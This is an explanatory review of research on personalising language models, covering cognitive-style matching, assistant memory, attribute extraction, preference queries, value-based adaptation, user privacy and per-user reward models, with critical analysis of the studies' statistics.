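The training method in *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) changes the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The data come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and give an award to replies that change their mind. The test covers 133 posts by 41 users. After learning from a user's earlier discussions, the model has to pick the award-winning reply to each post from among an average of 47.5 others.

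The researchers first fine-tuned a model on one user's history. They had it write a profile of the user and answer the user's old posts again, and kept the posts it answered correctly. For each of these, they gave a copy of the original model the profile, the post and the correct reply, and had it write reasoning to connect them. They discarded any reasoning that ended in the wrong answer and trained the user's model on the rest. At test time, the user's model writes a profile and a chain of reasoning before it chooses a reply.

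Llama 3.1 8B ranked the winning reply in its top three 36.8% of the time without personalisation, 43.0% after fine-tuning on the user's history, and 45.8% with personalised reasoning as well. Across six models, adding the reasoning changed the average of four ranking measures by −0.3 to +4.1 points. With only 133 posts, the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. Generic step-by-step reasoning often did worse than no reasoning.

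Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system used each person's history by swapping in another user's profile and training. Performance fell, most of all when the two users were similar. The researchers suggest that a similar user's model confidently applies slightly wrong preferences, while a very different user's model has little influence on the answer.

The content of the reasoning therefore changes with the user. But the reasoning is about the user, such as which kinds of argument have persuaded them before, and need not resemble how they think. The training examples are also justifications that a model wrote after seeing the correct answer. A reply can change someone's mind without being sound, so a model that gets better at this task may be learning to persuade people without helping them reason.

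### Whether matching a style helps

Adapting to cognitive style assumes that people do better with explanations that match their style, an assumption educational psychologists call the matching hypothesis. A popular version holds that "visual learners" should have pictures and "verbal learners" should have text. In a 2008 review of learning styles, Harold Pashler, Mark McDaniel, Doug Rohrer and Robert Bjork argued that to support the hypothesis, researchers would have to assign people of each style at random to each kind of teaching, give everyone the same test, and find that the best method for one group is not the best for the other. They found few studies with this design, and several of those contradicted the hypothesis. A 2024 meta-analysis by Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger found a modest average benefit from matching, but the best method differed between groups for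 only about a quarter of the learning outcomes.

A model needs to match its explanations to a user's cognitive style only if there is a crossover, meaning that people with different styles learn more from different kinds of explanation. If Ben likes to follow a process and learns more from step-by-step explanations, Anna, whose style differs, should get the same steps unless she learns more without them.

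Anderson and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with a language model, although they collected ratings instead of test scores. They recruited 53 professional software engineers who had never used COBOL, an old programming language. Llama 3 70B explained three short COBOL programs, with prompts that listed questionnaire statements the user would probably agree or disagree with. Each engineer saw one explanation that matched their style, one written for the opposite style and one with no adaptation, each for a different program. They then gave 16 ratings of each explanation, covering feelings, trust, mental effort and usefulness. The researchers counted a rating as higher or lower if a group's average moved by at least 10% of the scale. These are the changes for two of the five styles, compared with the unadapted explanation:

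| Engineers | Matching explanation | Opposite explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Learn by process | 12 higher | 4 higher |
| Learn by tinkering | 11 higher | 10 higher |
| Lower confidence | 6 higher, 1 lower | 1 higher, 11 lower |
| Higher confidence | 1 higher, 2 lower | 5 higher, 6 lower |

Tinkerers liked the process explanation almost as much as their own, so giving everyone the process explanation would have worked nearly as well as matching. Lower-confidence engineers seemed to need something different, while the explanation for higher-confidence engineers barely changed their ratings. For attitudes to risk, matching helped only the risk-tolerant. Matching lowered ratings among engineers who gather information comprehensively, and lowered them further among those who enjoy technology for its own sake. Some of this last group objected to greetings such as "A COBOL enthusiast, eh?"

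Each row of the table averages ratings from as few as about five engineers. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of a fifth of the scale, two independent averages of five ratings will differ by at least 10% of the scale about four times in ten by chance alone. The same engineers supplied both averages, which should reduce the noise, but each person's 16 ratings also tend to be correlated, so twelve higher ratings are much weaker evidence than twelve separate findings.

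The model added new content for process learners, explaining the purpose of each part of the program, but for less confident engineers it mostly added encouragement. One engineer admitted that a friendly greeting had improved their opinion of the model, even though they could see the psychology behind it. Ratings like these measure how much people like an explanation, so an engineer who feels reassured may rate it highly and still misread the program.

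Buçinca and colleagues measured decisions and learning directly, though their system did not use a language model. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for fictional people. For each question, the system could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to data from 142 people to work out which kind of help to give in each situation. They did this separately for people with low and high need for cognition, and for two goals, immediate accuracy and later learning.

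When the goal was accuracy, the best kind of help did not differ significantly between the two groups. Both did best with a recommendation and explanation when the AI was right, and no help when it was wrong. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, this policy led to better decisions than always giving a recommendation and explanation. But it worked only because the researchers told the system when its advice was wrong, which a real system would have to estimate.

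When the goal was learning, need for cognition did matter. The system more often gave people with low need for cognition an explanation without a recommendation, or help on request. In the smaller experiment, those people did better on later questions, answered without help, than similar people under the accuracy policy. But they did no better than people who had always received a recommendation with an explanation, and in the larger experiment the learning and accuracy policies gave similar results. Everyone received a policy designed for their own group, so the experiments did not test the effect of a mismatched policy.

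In the smaller experiment, Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants who trusted the system more tended to rely on it more when it was wrong, although the link was only marginal among people with high need for cognition. Adapting explanations until users trust them could therefore make users' decisions worse. A better test would give people language-model explanations that either match or oppose their cognitive style, then ask them to solve a new problem without the model a few days later.

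### Inferring a style from conversation

Even if matching does help, few users will want to fill in a questionnaire before they ask a question. A system could instead infer their style from what they say, but the inference is useful only if the same evidence gives the same result each time. Krzemińska and colleagues tested this on 15 recorded call-centre conversations, divided into 552 segments averaging about six seconds. GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored every segment four times on a large set of measures covering emotion, engagement, intention and other states, including 23 measures of cognitive style.

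The researchers calculated repeatability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

B is the variation between segments, W is the variation between repeated runs on the same segment, and k is the number of runs. If B is 9, W is 1 and k is 4, the ICC is 8/12, or 0.67. Averaging the four runs raises the ICC to (B − W)/B, or 0.89, because some of the random variation cancels out. Averaging works for analysing calls afterwards but is less practical for a chatbot that has to reply at once.

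Only 31 of 213 measures reached a repeatability of 0.9 on a single run with all three models. No cognitive-style measure was among them, because the best scored 0.74 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the later Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 14 style measures that gave usable results were almost perfectly repeatable. A developer would therefore need to retest repeatability after every change of model.

Repeatable scores can still be wrong. Only nine of the 31 stable measures had nearly the same values with all three models, so at least some of the models must have been wrong on many of the other 22. The study also tested only whether a model gives the same scores again, not whether the caller shows the same style from one conversation to the next, as the definition of a cognitive style requires.

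To check whether an inferred style is correct, researchers have to compare it with something the person does. In *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025), participants wrote about a recent decision, then took part in an experiment that classified their decision style by how their preferences shifted as they decided. Given a random pair of people with different styles, features of their writing could be used to tell which person had which style about 80% of the time. But a description of a decision reveals much more about how someone decides than an ordinary request to a chatbot does. For a developer who wants to adapt to need for cognition, it would be quicker to ask the four questions that Buçinca and colleagues used, and later inferences could be checked against the answers.

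## Learning about the user and adapting through the prompt

Once a system has learned something about a user, by asking or by inferring it from conversation, it has to use that information, whether it concerns cognitive style, a food allergy or a dislike of bullet points. The method that needs the fewest resources leaves the model unchanged and adds text about the user to its context, which is everything the model reads before it writes an answer. Anna and Ben then use the same model, and only the text that accompanies their questions differs.

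### What deployed assistants remember

Custom instructions are the simplest way to personalise an assistant through the prompt. The user writes directions such as "keep answers short" on a settings page, and the assistant receives them with each question. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory builds up from past chats, saved notes and, depending on the user's plan and region, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

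OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed since its launch in April 2024. At first the model wrote short notes during a conversation when the user gave a strong cue, such as telling it to remember something. The notes went out of date, so a user who had once asked for dinner in Singapore might still get Singapore restaurants after flying home. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that picks out useful details from past chats without being asked. Since June 2026 a stronger version has kept a running summary, which it updates to show that a planned trip has happened once the trip is over.

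Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test scores for ChatGPT's memory. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to known preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. But OpenAI's examples of these tests all use prompts where the remembered detail matters, such as a vegetarian's request for meal ideas, so an assistant that brought up vegetarianism in every conversation could do just as well on them.

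Claude saves short topic files while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans it can also search old conversations by retrieval-augmented generation, which finds passages that match a request and adds them to the context. In early 2026 Google let paying users in the United States connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube to its Gemini assistant, which also drew on past chats and the user's instructions. Gemini's "Try without personalization" option rewrites an answer without any of this material, so a user can compare the two versions.

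A summary kept in the context is available for every question, but most of it is irrelevant to any one of them. A search adds only what it finds, and may miss a detail that matters. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a third method, in which a separate model infers a profile from the user's earlier chats and rewrites each new prompt to suit it. This works even with models whose parameters are secret, but they trained the separate model on conversations with simulated users.

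### Extracting facts about the user

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, split personalisation into three steps to see where it goes wrong: extracting attributes of the user from past conversations, selecting the ones relevant to a new prompt, and writing an answer that uses them. They collected 550 conversations by 50 real users from WildChat, a public set of chatbot logs, and paid annotators to judge the results of each step. They had no names for the users, so they treated each IP address as one user, which means that people who share an address are combined into one profile.

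An attribute here is a lasting fact or preference, such as "user is a Java developer". Llama 3.3 70B listed the attributes, and three annotators marked each one as accepted, uncertain or rejected. They covered 1,983 attributes from 47 of the real users and 30 users in three synthetic datasets. The share of attributes with problems was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. A synthetic conversation usually starts from a written profile, so it contains clear facts to find. Real people paste in other people's documents, ask on behalf of a friend, or try something once out of curiosity.

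Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify why 1,225 cases were uncertain. In 53.9%, the extractor had overgeneralised by inferring a lasting trait from little evidence. For example, it recorded that a user "is learning French" after a single request for a translation. In another 20.3%, the visible conversation didn't support the attribute. In 16.1%, the extractor had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user, such as five years of marketing experience mentioned in a fictional cover letter.

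A single request for a French translation is weak evidence that the user is learning French. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are learning French, and that 60% of learners ask for a French translation in a given month, as do 5% of everybody else, for a menu or a work email. Of those who ask, 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.049), or about 20%, are learners. A second, independent request would raise that to about 75%, but two requests from one person are seldom independent. Someone with a French supplier, for example, will keep getting French emails. The system can accurately record only that the user once asked for a French translation, which is hardly worth storing.

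To catch these errors, Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the annotators' judgments. It flagged 93% of the problematic attributes, but about four in ten of its flags were false alarms. They sent flagged attributes back to the extractor for revision. In a trial on 250 attributes, this raised the acceptance rate from 58% to above 90%.

That is a large improvement for a check that takes little compute, but the acceptance rate is easy to raise. At the error rates Zhang and colleagues report for RoBERTa, deleting every flagged attribute would also raise acceptance to about 92%, though it would remove roughly a third of the sound attributes. Revision should save many of those, but it can also make an attribute acceptable by making it vague. The trial did not test whether the revised attributes led to better answers.

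### Selecting what is relevant

For the second step, Zhang and colleagues paired 41 prompts with the real users' attributes to make 3,969 combinations. Three annotators and five models labelled whether each attribute should affect the answer at all. Each annotator marked about 20% of the combinations as relevant, while the models marked between 40% and 60%. For instance, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question, on the grounds that the answer could draw a link to creative processes.

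The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators, and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. A developer therefore can't correct the over-selection by asking a second model, because it will probably make the same mistake.

Models also select too many attributes, which compounds the errors from extraction. At best, 37% of the attributes a model picked were relevant according to most annotators. If 58% of extracted attributes are sound, and soundness is independent of relevance, only about a fifth of the attributes that reach the prompt are both sound and relevant.

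Searching for attributes that resemble the prompt did worse still. On a combined measure of missed and mistaken selections, where 1 is perfect, matching by words scored 0.24 and matching by meaning 0.38, while the five models scored between 0.43 and 0.52. Relevance often depends on knowledge of the world. For example, a request for a weekend itinerary in Rome shares no words with "uses a wheelchair", but the wheelchair should change most of the answer.

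Training helped more than rewording the instructions. After reinforcement learning on the annotators' decisions, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.42 to 0.64, above all five of the larger models. It also became more selective and missed about a third of the relevant attributes, up from 6%. The greater selectivity is worth those misses for most attributes, but not for an allergy or wheelchair use, so a product might reasonably keep a short list of facts that always stay in the context.

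### Writing the answer

In the last step, the five models received only attributes that most annotators had called relevant, so any weakness came from how the models wrote their answers. The same annotators compared each personalised answer with a generic one on a five-point scale. They judged 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. On average, they rated personalised answers slightly better than generic ones for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and slightly worse for two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

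Since "no better" includes ties, the result is closer to no effect than to harm. The judgements also came from annotators who didn't know the users. They could notice a clumsy reference to someone's job but couldn't tell whether an explanation suited the person who asked for it, so the user might have liked the personalised answer more or less than the annotators did. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another. Zhang and colleagues accept that the person who receives the answer should ideally judge it.

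Models rated the same answers higher than people did, and even the best model's ratings correlated only modestly with the human ones (about 0.37). Several open models gave extra credit to answers that explicitly mentioned a user's attribute, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators' ratings were almost the same with and without such phrases. Models that used these phrases more often in their own answers also gave them more credit as judges, although that pattern rests on just five models. A developer who tunes a product to score well with a model judge could easily end up with more of these phrases but no better advice.

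### Asking instead of inferring

A system can ask a user whether they are learning French instead of guessing. But asking takes up the user's time, and people often can't put into words what they like. They can usually still choose between two examples. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a method that relies on such choices.

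UserAlign first has a model write 20 answers to the user's question, or draw 40 pictures. It represents each answer or picture as a list of numbers and assumes that the user scores it by a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that are hidden from the system. When the user chooses between two options, UserAlign rules out every set of weights that would have given the rejected option a higher score.

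Suppose Anna asks what to cook tonight, and two numbers describe each dish. The first runs from −1 (mild) to 1 (hot) and the second from −1 (meat) to 1 (vegetarian). The options are a lentil curry (1, 1), a chicken vindaloo (1, −1), a mushroom risotto (−1, 1) and a roast chicken (−1, −1). If her weights on the two numbers are s and v, the curry scores s + v and the risotto −s + v. She picks the risotto over the curry, so s is at most zero. The vindaloo therefore can't beat the roast chicken, because they differ only in spice. Her one choice has ruled out two dishes, including one she wasn't asked about. Asking her to choose between the risotto and the roast chicken then finds her favourite.

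The choice of questions matters more when there are more candidate answers. For each question, UserAlign pairs the answer that looks best so far with the one that could still beat it by the largest margin under any weights not yet ruled out. It stops when no other answer could win by more than a chosen tolerance. In the realistic tests, each text answer was represented by 64 numbers instead of two. With so many dimensions and only 20 answers, rejecting one answer seldom rules out another with certainty, so the system relies more on its best estimate of the weights, which gives lower scores to answers that resemble the rejected ones.

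Pădurean and colleagues tested this with 960 people recruited online. At the end, each person compared the chosen answer with the model's standard reply. The table shows how often people preferred the chosen answer when they followed their own tastes. The middle column gives the results when the system estimated people's weights from randomly selected questions.

| Task | No questions, random pick | Random questions | UserAlign |
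|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, 5 questions | 44% | 73% | 79% |
| Food advice, 10 questions | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Images, 10 questions | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Images, 20 questions | 42% | 79% | 82% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few questions. For food, five questions raise the win rate by 35 points over a random pick, and the next five add only 7. Asking any questions at all matters much more than how they are chosen. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so UserAlign's lead over random questions could be due to chance for images and is only moderately convincing for food. Familiarity may also have helped the leading answer win, because people saw it in question after question but saw the standard reply only at the end.

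UserAlign is fast because it treats every choice as error-free. Pădurean and colleagues defend this for short sessions about a single task, in which people tend to know what they want. But if someone makes a mistake on one choice in ten, ten choices will include at least one mistake about 65% of the time, and a single mistake can permanently eliminate the person's true weights. When the choices contradict one another, the system uses the weights that fit them best, and it still did well in simulations where users chose with some randomness.

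Ten questions are a lot to answer when choosing one dinner, and UserAlign doesn't carry what it learns over to the next request. It therefore suits occasional tasks with a lasting result, such as designing a logo, better than everyday chat. In everyday chat, a sensible compromise is to infer user attributes silently and ask about one only when the answer would change the reply.

### Adapting to a person's values

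A questionnaire can also replace many small questions if the answers apply widely. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a 57-item questionnaire that gives a score for each of the 19 values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The scores are relative to the person's own average, so a negative score means the person cares less about that value than about most of the others.

When a user asks for advice, a language model rates the relevance of each value to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value and selects the two values with the highest products. Suppose Anna asks whether to leave a steady job to join a start-up. The scores below are invented.

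| Value | Anna's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal security | +0.9 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Freedom of action | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Achievement | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The prompt instructs the model to prioritise security and freedom and to give less weight to achievement. Nature matters most to Anna, but the prompt omits it because it isn't relevant to the question. If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual request, the system leaves the answer unchanged.

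Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried two ways to strengthen the effect, activation steering and light fine-tuning. Activation steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They compared the activations for texts that express a value with those for texts that don't, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. For fine-tuning, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained one set per value with DPO, so the same 19 sets can serve every user.

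Another language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between that order and the user's own. A second model judged the logic of the advice from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Match with the user's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 4.0 |
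| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Selected values plus activation steering | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| Selected values plus light fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.4 |

The demographic details added almost nothing. Fine-tuning without the selected values in the prompt scored 0.38, about the same as the prompt by itself, so the two seem to add different things. The stronger methods scored lower for logic, though the real drop may be smaller than the one in the table. When 52 people rated a sample of the answers, they gave the fine-tuned ones 3.9 for logic, while the model judge gave them 3.4.

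Human readers also noticed less personalisation. In a second check, 51 people rated from 1 to 6 how strongly answers expressed particular values. Selecting values in the prompt raised the rating for those values from 4.44 to 4.62, which most users would probably not notice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately didn't ask people in either check whether the advice suited their own values, because the answers would also reflect other qualities of the writing.

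Users who put self-enhancement (status, power, achievement and wealth) first got the least well-matched answers under every method. Personalisation still raised their correlation a good deal, from close to zero. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that general alignment training causes the gap by making models cautious and considerate by default, and so harder to steer towards ambition. They don't test this explanation, but a similar gap appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

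The method applies to a limited part of what people ask. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a quarter of those seeking personal advice involved a conflict between values.

### What users accept

A profile of someone's values is sensitive, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh say it should be used only with informed, revocable consent, whether it comes from a questionnaire or from behaviour. They also warn that advice fitted to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, so the same profile would help someone who wants to influence that person.

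People seem fairly relaxed about what an assistant infers about them, as long as the inferences stay with the assistant. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. The paper distinguishes memory, which stores what a user has said, from inference, which goes beyond it. For example, a model can guess at someone's health and how they get on with their manager from a request for help with a sick leave email, even though the request describes neither.

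The 18 participants rated 215 inferences, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that participants found intrusive averaged 3.2 for comfort when they were unsurprising and 1.7 when they were surprising. One participant objected when the system inferred a habit from a single request, which is the error that Zhang and colleagues found most often.

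Participants called 166 of the inferences (77%) accurate, but considered 23 of those not worth the system knowing. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another felt that inferring gender identity from legal records was a violation given the political climate.

Participants' comfort depended most on who would use the inference, averaging 3.8 for the AI company, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has already introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations. All 18 participants had agreed to put their chat history through a research tool, and most used chatbots daily, so the general public may well be less comfortable.

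For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 users who had obtained their ChatGPT records under the GDPR, the European data-protection law. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from the older system of saved notes. For 96% of these entries, they found no request to remember anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently, but ChatGPT clearly saved most entries without being asked.

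Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of the entries. That is less alarming than it sounds, because 73% of those entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Others were much more personal, such as a note that a user had felt lonely despite having friends and family. Personal data as the GDPR defines it appeared in 28% of entries, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked. The 28% and 35% figures are approximate, because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

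Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's memory is mostly faithful, since 84% of entries were grounded in what users had written. This test is lenient because it measures the words an entry shares with the user's whole history. When GPT-4o judged meaning instead, it rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That is a fair guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else.

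Anthropic and OpenAI now handle sensitive material differently. By default, Claude does not store information about topics such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will remember for meal plans only if the user turns sensitive topics on. Even then, Claude does not store some details, such as criminal history and immigration status. OpenAI warns on its current help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and recommends an unpersonalised temporary chat for anything the user wants to keep out of memory.

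Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to correct wrong inferences and restrict the use of accurate ones. ChatGPT and Claude both let users correct what the assistant remembers, but ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details that the system can still use, whereas Anthropic says that Claude's list is complete. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes references to a subject less frequent without deleting the source. In both assistants, deleting a conversation may not delete a saved memory that came from it. To make ChatGPT forget something, a user has to delete the memory, the original chat and every other copy, including any in a connected email account.

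## Training a model or reward model to fit each user

A user's choices can show a preference that nobody has put into words, so no prompt can describe it. Training on preference pairs can fit such a preference directly. A developer can train either the language model itself or a reward model that scores answers for one user. The reward model can then be used to guide further training of the language model or to pick the best of several drafts (best-of-N sampling).

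The main difficulty is that each user provides little data. PRISM participants averaged only 5.7 conversations each (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*). A general reward model learns from tens of thousands of choices or more. Most designs therefore share nearly all of the model between users and fit only a small part to each person. They differ mainly in what that part is.

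### A separate model for each user

The simplest design shares nothing. Each user u gets a reward model with its own parameters θᵤ, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over that user's pairs alone:

−Σ log σ( r(x, chosen; θᵤ) − r(x, rejected; θᵤ) )

A separate model for each user can learn any preference, even one nobody else has. But a model with millions of parameters can fit a handful of choices in many ways, most of which predict the next choice badly. If all five responses Anna chose happen to contain a numbered list, her model may learn to reward numbered lists, even though she chose those responses for their brevity. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reject separate models for this reason in *One Adapts to Any*.

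LoRA adapters reduce the resources needed to fit a model to each user. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small adapter on two weight matrices in each of 32 layers has about 4.2 million parameters and takes up roughly 8 megabytes. Adapters for a thousand users would fit on a laptop, while adapters for a million would need about 8 terabytes of storage and a million training runs.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested separate adapters on 50 users with long writing histories in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on everyone's texts, then trained an adapter on each user's own. They scored the results by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote (1 is a perfect match). The adapters raised the score from 0.367 to 0.375 for research paper abstracts, from 0.441 to 0.460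 for product reviews, from 0.224 to 0.227 for headlines and from 0.308 to 0.339 for book reviews.

These gains are small, given that the users had supplied far more data than most people would. When Jin and colleagues added preference training, one model shared by all 50 users scored higher than separate models for each user on all three tasks they compared (0.448 against 0.391 for abstracts). They suggest that the separate models did worse because each user's data were too few and too noisy.

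### A learned embedding for each user

Personalised DPO (P-DPO), the method that Li, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains one language model for everybody and gives each user an embedding. The embedding takes the form of extra vectors in front of the prompt, which the model reads as if they were words. Each preference pair contributes twice to the loss:

loss = α · L(user's embedding) + (1 − α) · L(generic embedding)

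L is the DPO loss on the pair, computed twice, once with the embedding of the user who made the choice and once with a generic embedding shared by all users. Setting α to 0 gives a pooled model. Setting α to 1 means the generic embedding is not trained on its own, so the system has no sensible default for new users. Values in between train both a model for known users and a fallback for everyone else.

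The embedding can be the generic one plus an offset that belongs to the user. If it fills ten word positions in a model that represents each word by 4,096 numbers, the system has to learn 40,960 numbers per user. That is a hundredth of the adapter above, but still a lot to learn from ten choices. The alternative is to build each embedding from a shared bank:

e = V · w

Suppose V holds ten embeddings that all users share, and w holds the user's ten weights. Training learns both, so users with similar tastes help shape the same embeddings. The system now learns only ten numbers about Anna, but it can't represent a taste that isn't a mixture of the ten embeddings.

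A new user starts with the generic embedding. Once they have made some choices, the system has to train further to learn their own embedding or weights. P-DPO therefore suits a stable group of users better than a service where most users are new.

### Inferring the user from a few choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces that extra training with a second network, the encoder. The encoder reads a few of the user's choices and estimates a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that stands for the user's taste. For each number it gives a mean and a variance, so the estimate includes its own uncertainty. The reward model takes z as an extra input, r(x, y, z), and the two networks train together to maximise

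E[ log σ( r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z) ) ] − β · KL( q(z | choices) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices, averaged over the encoder's estimate q of z. The second term is a penalty that grows as q moves away from p, a standard bell curve that is the same for every user. The estimate for a user who has revealed little therefore stays close to the average.

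VPL needs no further training for a new user. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it took 0.2 milliseconds per user to estimate tastes from choices, after a language model had processed those choices. But the encoder needs data from many training users, with several choices each, to learn how choices relate to tastes.

The penalty can also lead the encoder to ignore users' choices. If a few choices improve the predictions only slightly, the encoder can do better by giving every user the same z, which avoids the penalty altogether. VPL then makes the same predictions for everyone, as a pooled model does. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that it happens when feedback is sparse.

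### A weighted sum of shared reward functions

Several newer methods give the reward the form that Kang's theorem assumes, with shared features and a separate set of weights for each user:

r(x, y, u) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

Here each feature φ is a learned reward function. Training these shared functions requires data from many people, but each person adds only K weights, where K is usually between 2 and 16.

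Suppose there are two functions, for brevity and depth, and a new user whose weights start at (0, 0). Let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. After each choice, the system moves the weights in the direction that makes the choice more probable:

w ← w + η · σ(−w·d) · d

The step size η is 1 here. The factor σ(−w·d) is the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice, so a surprising choice moves the weights further. All the numbers are invented.

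| | Feature difference d (brevity, depth) | Probability the model gave to this choice | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) |
| First choice | (1, −0.5) | 50% | (0.5, −0.25) |
| Second choice | (0.5, −1) | 62% | (0.69, −0.63) |

The system now compares two new answers. The first is longer and deeper than the second, so the differences in brevity and depth are (−1, 1). The weighted sum is −0.69 − 0.63 = −1.32, and σ(−1.32) is about 0.21, so the model predicts a 21% chance that the user prefers the first answer.

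The prediction is fairly confident, perhaps too confident, for one based on two choices. If the user made the second choice by mistake and preferred the other answer, the correct weights would be (0.19, 0.37) and the prediction would be 55%. The system also can't separate the effects of brevity and depth, because the briefer answer was the shallower one both times. For an answer that is both briefer and deeper by (1, 1), the model predicts 52%, hardly better than a guess. The system would learn more from a pair of answers that differ in only one feature.

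Real systems must also learn the features. LoRe (2025) learns the functions and the training users' weights together. PReF (2025) starts from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table of users' choices into a few underlying patterns. PAL, first published in 2024, represents each user as an ideal point in a space of answers and scores an answer higher the closer it lies to that point. Each user's point is a mixture of a few shared prototypes. All three fit a new user's numbers by repeated small adjustments, much like the ones above.

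#### Allowing for uncertainty

Lee and colleagues object that these methods treat an estimate from three choices the same as one from a hundred. Their method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), combines weighted reward functions with an encoder like VPL's. The encoder turns each choice into an estimate with a variance, and VRF averages the estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose one choice puts Anna at 0.8 on some scale with a variance of 1, and a more informative choice puts her at 0.2 with a variance of 0.25. The second gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 0.32, with a variance of 0.2.

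VRF describes each shared function by its own mean and variance, and gives Anna more weight on the functions whose mean and variance are closest to hers. The weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative, so the user in the worked example, with a weight of −0.63 on depth, would need a separate function that rewards simplicity.

The training loss also discounts predictions on which the functions disagree:

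P(a over b) = σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

Here m is the weighted average of the score gaps from the different functions, v is their weighted variance, and π is the constant 3.14... Suppose Anna's weight is split evenly between two functions, one favouring answer a by 3 and the other favouring answer b by 1. Then m is 1 and v is 4, and accounting for the variance lowers the predicted chance that she picks a from 73% to 65%.

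This formula can't distinguish a user whose taste is unknown from one who cares about two things equally, because both have evenly spread weights. In the averaging step, the combined variance depends only on the variances of the separate choices, so two contradictory choices give the same confidence as two that agree, unless the encoder has already marked the contradictory ones as uncertain.

On PRISM, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model. Its stated probabilities improved more, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 8.4 percentage points for the pooled model to 2.7 for VRF. More reliable probabilities help a system decide when to ask the user a question. But VRF's advantage in accuracy depends on both the discount and a term that keeps the shared functions distinct. When Lee and colleagues removed either one, accuracy fell to 58.2%,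 below the pooled model.

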